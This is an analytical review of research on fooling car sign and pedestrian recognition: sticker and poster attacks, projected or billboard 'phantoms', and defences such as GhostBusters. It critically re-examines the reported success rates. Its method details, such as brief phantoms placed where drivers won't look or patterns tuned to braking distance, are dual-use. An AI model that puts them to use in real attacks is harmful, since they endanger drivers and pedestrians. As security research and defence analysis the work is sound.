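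In the video, the driver braked at about 50 mph (80 km/h). MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", but that was the increase in the set speed, which nobody let the car reach. The researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance might prevent a crash.

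McAfee reported its findings to Tesla in September 2019 and to Mobileye in early October. Both companies expressed interest, but neither planned to change the cars already on the road. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Owners could not upgrade to a newer generation.

Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) quotes a statement in which the company said that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, and that driverless cars would also use other data, such as maps. If people read the sign as 85, it is a defaced sign and not an adversarial example. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape, but neither company tested this on drivers. Mobileye's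 argument also overlooks that a driver who misreads the sign for a moment still knows that an ordinary 35 mph road does not have a limit of 85, whereas a car needs a map or some other plausibility check to reject the number.

McAfee also tested a newer vehicle, from 2020, with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it, but called this testing "very limited". The newest Teslas at that time no longer had Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs. McAfee said that more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras, but this figure cannot be used to estimate how many would speed up, because the team had shown the acceleration only in Teslas with one generation of hardware.

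### Four recent cars and three published attacks

McAfee's test involved one camera and one kind of sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues, who presented their work at the security conference NDSS in 2025, wanted to know how well published attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. This gave them five functions to attack, because two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car, called C2 in the paper, doing both.

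The team agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four cars, but it published a list of five models that included them: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

It chose three hiding attacks that had worked on models unknown to the attacker. Two were RP2 and the stickers of Zhao and colleagues, usually called SIB after the title *Seeing isn't Believing*. The third, FTE, comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which reported that the attack had success rates above 90% against YOLO v5 in driving tests and also fooled the sign recognition of a brand-new car.

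None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and from correspondence. Against the original target models, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within about three percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of SIB reached 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the original. Poor reproduction of the attacks is therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

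The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the resulting stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph (40 km/h) sign. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions, running each three times. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the sign positioned according to American law. The car started about 50 metres away, too far to recognise the sign, and approached at 5 mph (8 km/h), the maximum allowed there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, meaning before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

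All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The two successes were against C2's stop-sign function, with RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. Both attacks failed when the surrogates were swapped. No attack affected any car's speed limit recognition, and FTE failed in every test, despite its reported success on a brand-new car.

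In the original papers, the three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on models unknown to the attacker (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). Part of the drop to 6.67% comes from a different way of counting, not from commercial networks being tougher than research models. Papers in this field generally count frames, while the new figure counts whole approaches. A sticker that hides a sign in 18.9% of frames would fail on practically every approach, even against the detector on which its makers measured that rate.

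This makes the RP2 result on C2, a recent car from a major brand, the surprising one. The attack had succeeded in 18.9% of frames on a research detector, but it kept a stop sign off the car's display in all three tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues concluded that some commercial functions can be much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than research models are. They reported the problem to the manufacturer.

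Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so the attacks behind the 28 zeros may still work some of the time. All the tests took place in bright daylight at one site, and because the cars are anonymous, nobody else can repeat the result on C2. The team estimated that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. It reached that figure by adding up the sales of whole brands, but a brand can use different cameras and software in different models.

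Low speed probably helped the cars. A camera that records 20 frames a second captures about 45 frames while a car covers 5 metres at 5 mph, but only about six at 35 mph, so a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. *AdROD* (2026) tested the effect of speed in a simulator, with a car approaching a stop sign that carried adversarial patches. Without the patches, the car stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With them, its performance with an undefended detector worsened rapidly as the speed rose. The shortage of frames also weakened one of the paper's defences, which has to follow the sign's movement for a while before it activates.

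### How cars remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues identified spatial memorization as a reason so many attacks failed. They parked each car, held up a sign by the roadside ahead for one to three seconds, then hid it. They waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. With a stop sign, the icon stayed on the display until the car had passed the empty spot. With a speed limit sign, the icon appeared only as the car passed the spot. Ordinary tracking could not produce this, so the cars had evidently stored the sign's type and position. A glimpse as short as one second could be enough to defeat an attack that hides the sign.

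Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because C1, the one car without it, resisted every attack, while C2, the only car to be fooled, had it. C1's detector must have recognised the stickered signs, or at least done so often enough for ordinary tracking. The team called spatial memorization one potential major factor, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Separating the effect of memory from that of a more robust detector would require testing a car whose memory can be turned off.

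### Success over a whole approach

Papers on sign attacks often report a success rate for each stretch of road, then average the rates or point out that most are high. Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed two other measures for cars with spatial memorization.

Divide the approach into n stretches, and let hᵢ be the probability that a hiding attack keeps the car from detecting the sign anywhere in stretch i. The attack succeeds only if it works in all of them. If the stretches are independent of one another, the probability of that is a product:

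hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

For an appearing attack, let aᵢ be the probability that the car detects the false sign in stretch i. One detection is enough, because the car then remembers the sign. The attack fails only if it fails everywhere, which has the probability (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ). Therefore:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

If the approach has five stretches, a hiding attack must work in all of them, so a 90% success rate in each gives an overall rate of 0.9⁵, or 59%. An appearing attack needs to work in only one, so a 30% success rate in each gives an overall rate of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Spatial memorization therefore makes a sign harder to hide and easier to plant, as an any-sensor rule does, but it combines detections over time rather than across sensors.

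The assumption of independence matters a good deal. A sticker that fails at 30 metres because of glare will probably fail at 25 metres too, so failures tend to fall on the same drives. If failures always fell on the same drives, the hiding attack in the example would succeed on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on only 30%, the same as their rates per stretch. If failures never fell on the same drive, the hiding attack would succeed on only 50% of approaches. The formulas also use the probability of getting through an entire stretch without a detection, whereas most published rates are shares of frames.

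### From missed frames to missed stops

A sign missing from the display is only an indirect measure of danger. Whether the car drives over the stop line matters more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reactions change what its camera records next, as they do on a road.

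The team printed full-size stop signs with published attacks and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They stood the signs at the roadside, whereas earlier studies had often driven straight at the sign. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a simulation, a car drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), and the simulator randomly deleted the car's detections of the sign to match the rates measured on the real prints. The rest of the car's software was realistic, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's driverless-car system Apollo, and speed control from openpilot, a driver-assistance product.

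The attacks caused no violations at all, in ten runs at each speed. Yet by the usual measure most of them looked effective, with RP2 on YOLO v2 scoring 71.2%. The distance ranges explain the contradiction. These are the shares of frames in which YOLO v2 found the sign:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
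| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

Beyond 20 metres, this detector almost never found a stop sign, with or without stickers, so the attack's near-perfect success rate there is not evidence that the stickers worked. An unaltered sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4% if averaged over the nine ranges in the same way. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers had a clear effect only in the last few metres, when it is too late to brake.

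The other attacks failed mostly because of the braking distance. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in most frames at 20 to 25 metres, but the detector found it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker was therefore always tracking the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could brake in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the car. Designers of earlier attacks had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes in equal proportion, but a camera on an approaching car records far more small, distant views than large ones. If a sign of width L is at distance D and the camera has focal length f, the sign's width in the image is s = f × L / D. A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres is therefore 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10. The car covers 20 metres while the sign grows by the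 first 30 pixels, but only 10 metres while it grows by the next 60. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The team sampled sizes in that proportion and limited the search to distances between the point where the detector first finds a clean sign and the point where the car can no longer stop.

Neither change achieved much alone in most of the tests. Together they raised the average violation rate from zero to around 70%, counting only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. With FTE and YOLO v5, the car ran the stop sign in every run at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph it did so in only 10%, even after a further improvement to the pattern. A slower car can brake later, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where detectors are hardest to fool.

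The "no violations" result also depended on the settings of the simulated car. At 35 mph, the team varied how many consecutive misses the tracker would tolerate and how hard the car could brake. With gentle braking, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Apollo and 50% with those of Autoware, another driverless-car system. With hard braking, it caused none under either. In tests with pedestrians instead of signs, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from detectors led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs, and the improved version in about 82%. Attacks on detectors are therefore not always harmless to the car as a whole.

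A weakness of the simulation is that it deletes detections at random. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, it has about a 5% chance of missing any given six frames in a row. Real misses come in runs because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a tracker that drops a sign after six consecutive misses would lose a real sign more often than a simulated one.

The two studies also define success differently, so an attack can succeed by one definition and fail by the other. With the improved FTE pattern, YOLO v5 missed the sign in 93.4% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but found it in all frames at 5 to 10 metres. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it crosses the stop line. But its display would have shown the stop sign just before the line, so Wang, Xie and colleagues would have recorded the attack as a failure. Their measure suits cars that only inform the driver,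 but a car that brakes by itself can't stop in time if it detects the sign at 8 metres, even with the sign then stored in memory.

### False signs from an image generator

The formulas for spatial memorization imply that appearing attacks should work well on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested two. Some of these researchers also worked on both studies by Wang and colleagues, so the three results do not come from independent teams.

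Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture from a written description. The description resembles that of a real sign but replaces the part people look for, so a stop sign might have a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". The software runs a detector on the picture and adjusts the generator's inputs to raise the detector's confidence that the picture shows a stop sign. A separate score measures how well the picture matches the ghost part of the description, which keeps the lettering from reappearing. Older attacks adjust individual pixels and tend to produce coloured noise, whereas DiffSign can only choose among pictures that the generator would plausibly make.

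Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two cars from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon. One car could not recognise stop signs, so they tested it with posters designed to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and the other with posters designed to pass for a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each arrangement ten times, with the poster straight ahead or to the side, and moved the car away between runs until its memory of the last sign had cleared. Someone in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

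This rate is far higher than any hiding attack achieved across the four cars tested by Wang, Xie and colleagues, which fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. The comparison is not a clean test of that prediction, because the attacks, cars and signs all differed. The test also recorded only whether the displays showed the sign, not whether the cars reacted to it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign are a small sample, and they too kept the brands secret.

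They studied braking only in simulation, where a driverless car stopped for a DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for posters made with older methods, including SIB. The detector recognised the DiffSign poster from 30 metres away but the SIB poster only from about 15, which left the car too little time to react.

In outdoor tests on research models, the posters succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Even the lower rate would be enough against a car with spatial memorization, because the chance of at least one success in six independent stretches at 47.8% each is 98%.

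DiffSign also transferred unusually well. In a digital test on eight detectors, it had an average success rate of 82.7%, though the team had computed it on only one of them. The SIB poster reached 98.6% on YOLO v3, for which Zhao and colleagues had designed it, but averaged 17.0% over all eight. Zhao and colleagues had reported much better transfer, with their posters succeeding against three other detectors in about half of outdoor frames. Differences between the test images, and between copies of the same detector, may explain some of the gap. In the closed-loop study, a SIB hiding pattern computed on one trained copy of Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on another copy.

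Ma and colleagues leave open why DiffSign transfers so well. One likely reason is that its pictures keep much of a sign's shape and colour, which any sign detector has to use. The team varied the descriptions to see which features mattered. When they removed the word "STOP", only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector reported one in 82% of the images. When they removed the octagonal shape instead, the detector's rate fell to 62%. It seems that people rely mainly on the lettering and that the detector relies on it much less.

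As with McAfee's tape, the picture may simply be a bad copy of a sign. But in a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Resemblance to a sign is not enough to fool the detector, since the success rate fell below 1% when the team generated pictures without the detector's guidance. However, the team tested only the guided pictures on the two cars. The posters are also conspicuous, since only 41% of participants thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

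Defences that look for suspicious patches had trouble with pictures this natural. NutNet, the most effective of the three defences Ma and colleagues tried, missed 44% of the attacks and cut detection of genuine signs to 4%, which makes it useless in a car. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but missed 83% of the attacks. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's content matches its label, caught the pictures without lettering but missed some with illegible scrawl. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to the words and numbers on a sign. An attacker would then have to print a legible "STOP" on the poster, which people would also recognise as a stop sign.

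## Projected pedestrians and stop signs on digital billboards

An attacker may not need to compute a pattern to make a car detect a false sign. Since 2019, a group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has fooled driver-assistance products with ordinary pictures of signs and people, projected onto a surface or shown on a screen. The group uses the term "phantom" for a picture that a system mistakes for the object it shows.

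### A speed limit projected from a drone

The work began with the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit for cars. It has a camera behind the windscreen and a small display, and it warns the driver but cannot brake or steer. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, fitted one to a Renault Captur, projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards them at about 25 km/h. The unit read the projections from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, depending on their size.

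The team then varied the signs' colour and shape to find out which features the unit checks. It detected signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but none of the seven wrong shapes the team tried, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star. It detected projections at every hour of the day, but most reliably in the evening and at night, when there is less daylight to wash them out.

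Checking a sign's shape is no defence here, because a projection of a round sign is also round. Checking its colour would have caught only the versions that the team had deliberately miscoloured. *bAdvertisement* (2022) later exploited the same insensitivity to colour by hiding signs in printed advertisements.

The team also projected 21 speed limits that it described as not used on real roads. It concluded that such signs mislead the system, but Mobileye did better than that suggests. The unit ignored 15 of them, including 0, 43 and 200, and read 5 correctly. It misread the other five as real limits: 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. Each time, it kept the first digit and the number of digits. Reading 69 as 60, when 70 is closer, suggests that the unit was matching the digits' appearance and not their value.

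In the final demonstration, the team drove the Renault through a city while a drone-mounted projector cast a sign onto a roadside building. The unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30. A plausibility check could have caught this error, as it could have caught the 85 mph reading in McAfee's test. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues report the same results in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop version.

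*MobilBye* proposes adding a machine-readable code to every real sign, containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. An attacker could not forge the signature, and a code copied to another place would give the wrong coordinates. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if the attacker can also make the car miscalculate its own position. The scheme would also take years to introduce, and until every sign had a code, cars would have to keep obeying signs without one.

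### Why an ordinary picture is enough

Developers train a detector on photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, signs and cars. Training adjusts the network until it finds those objects and ignores the rest of the scene. The network comes to rely on the outlines, edges and colours that distinguish a pedestrian from a hedge, because using them reduces its errors. But distinguishing a pedestrian from a picture of one does not reduce its errors unless the training images include such pictures and someone has labelled them as false.

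The Ben-Gurion group attributes detectors' vulnerability to phantoms to the absence of those examples. It describes detectors as feature matchers, which accept a projected stop sign because it has the right outline, lettering and usually colours. A driver also recognises the projection as a stop sign, but knows that traffic authorities do not project signs onto trees.

Stickers computed to fool one network tend to lose their effect on others. Phantoms avoid this problem because all sign detectors respond to things that look like signs. When the Ben-Gurion group tested projected signs on seven research detectors, between 81.2% and 99.7% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the detector. A more accurate detector would probably be no safer, because it would also recognise the picture more reliably.

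In *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Moiseev (2021) says the new element is the use of unmodified images, since the attacker doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. The attacker still has to get a projector near the road or break into a billboard's computer.

### A pedestrian made of light

For *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer by itself. The car's HW2.5 hardware was newer than the Mobileye-based system in the Teslas that McAfee fooled.

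The team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a person ahead, and the car automatically braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). A team member held the projector because local rules did not allow drones near roads.

*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an October 2020 Wired article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, reported that the researchers had made a Tesla stop for a phantom pedestrian, but the team's own figures show that the car slowed by 4 mph. This shows that the car braked in response to the image, but not how it would respond at 70 mph, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

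In another test from the same period, the car followed projected lane markings across the yellow line into the oncoming lane, according to *Phantom of the ADAS*, a January 2020 copy of the project's web page (Paganini, 2020). This is arguably more dangerous than braking for no reason, since a braking car stays where other drivers expect it.

*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article that the university also reposted, judged that the Tesla had mostly responded "pretty reasonably" to deliberate attempts to confuse it. It pointed out that in the lane test the driver braked and took control, as a driver using this kind of system should. But it also cited a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it was fine to nap, which weakens its defence of the car.

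Tesla likewise told the researchers, in a reply quoted by Wired, that Autopilot is for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use it that way. An attentive driver can cancel unwanted braking within a second or so, but the driver behind still has to react to the braking before then.

### How long a phantom has to last

A driver would easily notice a pedestrian projected onto the road, but might overlook an image that appeared for only a fraction of a second. The team therefore wanted to know how briefly it could show a phantom and still have the car detect it.

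The researchers placed a white screen two metres in front of the Model X and projected stop signs onto it from 24 videos, each running at 24 frames a second. In one video the sign appeared for a single frame at a time, about 41 milliseconds, in another for two frames, and so on up to a full second. They also varied when the sign appeared within each second, because the car's camera captures frames on its own schedule and might have caught a sign with fixed timing unusually often or unusually rarely.

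The success rate in this test is the share of appearances that the car detected. It reached 100% for signs shown for longer than 416 ms, or about ten frames.

The 100% detection rate at ten frames comes from a video with only 15 appearances of the sign, compared with 24 in the one-frame video, because a longer sign can start at fewer places within a second. If the team played each video once, a sign that the car detected 85% of the time would still have had about a one in eleven chance of being detected all 15 times. The perfect scores at all the longer durations make luck a less likely explanation. A bigger limitation is that a sign on a screen two metres away fills far more of the image than a sign across a junction, so 416 ms may be too short on a real approach.

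A minimum duration is a sensible design choice because a stop sign detected in one frame and missing from the next is most likely a mistake. The software therefore waits for more frames, which Moiseev explains as protection against false alarms from things like dirt on the lens. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres during a 125 ms wait and nearly 7 metres during a 400 ms wait. A developer could defeat brief phantoms by requiring a full second of consistent detections, but the car would then travel almost 17 metres before responding to a real pedestrian.

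### A stop sign in an advertisement

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) next showed the phantom on a screen. *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* describes a test on a closed campus road with a Model X that had Tesla's newer HW3 hardware. Instead of hacking a real billboard, the team used a 42-inch television, powered from another car, to play a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They had inserted a stop sign that appeared briefly in the upper left corner of the advertisement. The car approached with Autopilot engaged, detected the sign and stopped in the road.

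How briefly the sign appeared depends on which of the team's accounts one reads. The project's web page, by Nassi and colleagues, states that a 125 ms stop sign made the Tesla stop. The paper on the demonstration gives 500 ms. The other sources support the paper:

| System | Test | Duration of the phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Projected speed limit, 2019 | 100 ms was enough; shorter failed |
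| Mobileye 630 | Sign in a video advertisement, 2020 | 125 ms |
| Tesla Model X | Projected stop sign, duration test | Always detected above 416 ms |
| Tesla Model X (HW3) | Stop sign in a video advertisement | 500 ms |

Both Wired and Moiseev attribute the 125 ms figure to Mobileye and a figure of about 400 ms to Tesla. The page that Paganini copied in January 2020 already featured an advertisement with a 125 ms phantom, months before the HW3 test was reported, so the number was probably left over from an older version of the page. A shorter phantom might still fool a Tesla occasionally, since detection began at shorter durations and became certain at 416 ms.

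The 500 ms figure is also somewhat uncertain. The paper reports that the sign appeared in nine consecutive frames, which would last 500 ms only at 18 frames a second. At the more usual 24 frames a second, they would last 375 ms.

A person can see a stop sign that appears for half a second if they are looking at that part of the screen. The team developed an algorithm to find the parts of an advertisement least likely to draw attention and placed the phantom there. Mirsky told Wired that the driver "won't even notice at all". This may often be true, since a driver watching the road has little reason to study the corner of a billboard, but the team tested how cars responded, not whether drivers noticed the phantom.

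The researchers also stress that a phantom, unlike a sticker, leaves no physical evidence. That is true at the roadside, but a car that records video may well keep a picture of the phantom, and an investigator who suspected a billboard could ask its operator what it had shown.

The demonstration shows that a production car can stop for a sign in an advertisement, but it gives no success rate over repeated approaches. The researchers told Wired that the technique would easily adapt to a highway billboard. A billboard above a highway is much farther from the camera than a television on a small road. A larger screen would compensate for the distance, but the researchers did not test one in these experiments.

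### "Better safe than sorry"

The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. A pedestrian projected onto a road has no body to reflect radio waves or sound, so the radar and ultrasonic sensors should have detected nothing. The car still braked when its cameras detected a person.

Nassi and colleagues write on the project page that this is "probably" the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. This would be an any-sensor rule, in the terms used earlier. Tesla did not say this. Its reply dealt with the driver's responsibility, and its press kit, quoted in the Ars Technica article, described the combination of eight cameras, radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors as an additional layer of safety.

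The researchers' inference fits the car's behaviour, but so do other designs. Ultrasonic sensors work over a few metres, which a car at 18 mph covers in less than a second, so they may not have been able to confirm or rule out a pedestrian when the braking began. If Tesla's engineers knew that their radar often missed pedestrians, they would have had good reason to ignore its failure to detect one, even in a system that carefully weighed data from all its sensors. The car may also have given partial weight to a detection by a single sensor, which would fit a drop of only 4 mph. An outsider who sees only the dashboard and the speedometer can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing the car's braking for a phantom with its braking for a solid dummy in the same place could help distinguish them.

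The pedestrian test shows that having radar and ultrasonic sensors did not stop the car from reacting to a picture.

The stop sign in the advertisement is much weaker evidence about fusion, although Nassi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from it. They argue that the car resolved a disagreement between its camera and its depth sensors by treating the phantom as real. But a screen is a flat, solid object like a real stop sign, and neither radar nor ultrasound can detect the image on it, so the sensors may not have disagreed in that test.

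Ben Nassi, who led the research, defended the presumed policy of braking for objects that other sensors don't confirm, even while attacking it. He told Wired that a system that ignores such objects "will probably have some accidents", because sensors also miss real things. Braking for a picture of a pedestrian is a nuisance and occasionally dangerous, but hitting a real person whom the radar missed is often fatal. The safer choice is less obvious for a stop sign on a fast road, since stopping in traffic is itself dangerous.

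Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told Wired that LiDAR would not have been susceptible, because it measures distance and does not detect what a billboard displays, and that the attacks would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. The Ben-Gurion group had not tested any such cars. Miller's argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected on the asphalt, where LiDAR would detect only bare road. It is less convincing for signs, because LiDAR that cannot detect what a billboard displays cannot read a real stop sign either.

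### GhostBusters

If the other sensors cannot establish whether a sign is real, the camera image may contain enough clues to do so. The 2020 work included a defence called GhostBusters, which classifies each detected sign as real or a phantom. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), the patent application, lists seven clues: size, angle, sharpness, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four, with a small neural network for each.

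- **Context.** This network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A pole by the road is a likely place and the sky is not.
- **Surface.** It receives a close crop of the sign in colour, in which bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- **Light.** It receives only the brightness of each pixel, taken as the highest of the red, green and blue values. Paint reflects light, and a projected sign is usually brighter than paint would be.
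- **Depth.** It receives the optical flow, which is the distance and direction that each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame.

The depth network works because nearby things shift faster across the image than distant ones as a car drives forward. If a point is x pixels from the centre of the image and Z metres ahead, and the car moves d metres straight towards the scene, the point shifts outwards by x × d / (Z − d) pixels. For example, when the car moves 1 metre, a sign on a pole 20 metres ahead and 150 pixels from the centre shifts by 150 / 19, or 7.9 pixels. The wall visible beside it, 60 metres ahead, shifts by 150 / 59, or 2.5 pixels. A sign projected onto that wall shifts by the same 2.5 pixels as the bricks around it.

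This test could mistake a real sign bolted to a wall for a projection, since the real sign also moves with the wall. The team concedes that flat objects such as signs are the exception to the depth check. Depth would be much more informative for pedestrians, who are not flat. *EyeDAS* (2022), a later defence, calls this kind of weakness in a car's perception "stereoblindness".

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the decision. It receives the activations from an inner layer of each of the other four networks, which carry more detail than a real-or-fake label. For 90% of the images, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others. The team considers this a strength, because combining networks that always agreed would be no better than using one.

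To train and test the system, the team drove through city streets at night, recording real signs with a dashboard camera, and then drove past signs projected onto nine different surfaces. The team used 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing, plus a separate collection for the context network. With the threshold set so that the system rejected no real sign in the test, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained on the same task caught 97.6% under the same condition. *Phantom Menace*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an earlier version without the depth network. That version also caught 97.6% but wrongly rejected 2% of real objects, which would be far too many for a car.

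The team then placed GhostBusters behind the seven research detectors. It reports that the attack success rate fell from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%. That is hard to reconcile with a system that catches 99.4% of phantoms, since it would let 0.6% through, sixty times as many. The team used two different thresholds and elsewhere summarises the result as less than 1% on average, which is the safer figure.

The five networks have about a million parameters in total and take 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card, so a car would lose almost no reaction time. Moiseev expected such checks to require "small clusters of supercomputers on wheels", which looks exaggerated.

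Attackers who know the defence can try to design a phantom that passes it. The team simulated this with eight published methods for computing adversarial examples, giving each full knowledge of the networks. Under attack, the committee's accuracy was higher than that of the individual networks by more than 50% on average, because hiding one clue can expose another. A smooth wall hides the projection's texture, but signs rarely belong in the middle of one. Headlights wash out a projection in front of the car, and making it brighter makes it easier for the light network to detect. The attacker also controls only the projected light and has little influence over how the surface behind it moves through the image.

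That comparison shows only that the committee is harder to fool than its members. It may still be easy to fool, and several defences against stickers failed once attackers adapted to them.

A more basic limit is that the phantoms in the collection were all projected at night, many of them onto rough surfaces. A digital billboard is smooth, bright in the daytime and built to face drivers, so the surface clue largely disappears and the light clue changes. The context network might still reject a stop sign surrounded by a hamburger advertisement. The GhostBusters figures therefore apply much better to the 2019 drone attack than to the 2020 billboard attack. They do not cover pedestrians at all, although the patent application claims the method for them.

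Zero false positives is also weaker evidence than it appears. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a detector that rejects about one real sign in 1,700 could still have achieved a perfect score. The cars in a single country pass millions of signs a day. A car fails to obey any real sign that the defence rejects, so a phantom detector that rejects too many real signs has the same effect as a hiding attack, even when there is no attacker.

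### Newer cars

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Tesla tests on a newer model. Later work has mostly used simulators and small robots.

*PHANTOM* (2025), which has the same name but uses a different method, tested anamorphic pictures in the driving simulator CARLA. These pictures are stretched so that they look right from one particular viewpoint, like the elongated letters that road crews paint on asphalt. They also rely on geometry instead of a computed texture, and they fooled several detectors. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the success rate reached 100% when the simulated car was within 7 to 8 metres. *PHANTOM* presents this short range as an advantage for the attacker, because the car detects the obstacle too late to do anything except brake hard.

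The short range could also protect the car. At 50 mph (80 km/h), the highest speed in the simulation, a car covers 8 metres in about 0.36 seconds. The Tesla of 2020 needed 0.416 seconds to detect a phantom reliably, so a car with a similar delay might have passed the picture before reacting to it. At 20 mph, the same distance takes 0.9 seconds, which would be enough time to detect it.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of two small research robots moving at walking pace. Each robot steered using a single camera and a network that predicted the point to drive towards. The robots steered well away from their normal course, much as the Model X had followed projected lines in 2020, but they had no defences and no second sensor that might have contradicted the camera. The experiment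 also compared how different attacks affect the robot's computer. Flooding it with data slows it down, which a monitoring program could detect. A phantom leaves processing time and frame rate almost unchanged because the computer processes the misleading scene normally.

The DiffSign posters provide the closest recent evidence for production cars. They differ from phantoms because Ma and colleagues computed them with the help of a detector, but both cars in that test detected a flat imitation by the road as a real sign.

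Hardware changes do not clearly favour the newer cars either. *PaniCar* (2025) cites Tesla's announcement that it was replacing ultrasonic sensors with its camera system. Because of their short range, the ultrasonic sensors were unlikely to expose a phantom in time to prevent braking, but without them the car has one fewer source of data to check its cameras against.

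## Light that changes how a real sign looks

In the attacks below, light from a projector, a laser or a lamp changes the camera's image of a genuine sign enough to confuse the network, while drivers still see the real sign. These attacks differ from the Ben-Gurion phantoms, which were pictures of whole objects that drivers could read as well as cars could. An attacker can switch the light on for one car and off for the next, which is not possible with a sticker.

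### A computed pattern on a stop sign

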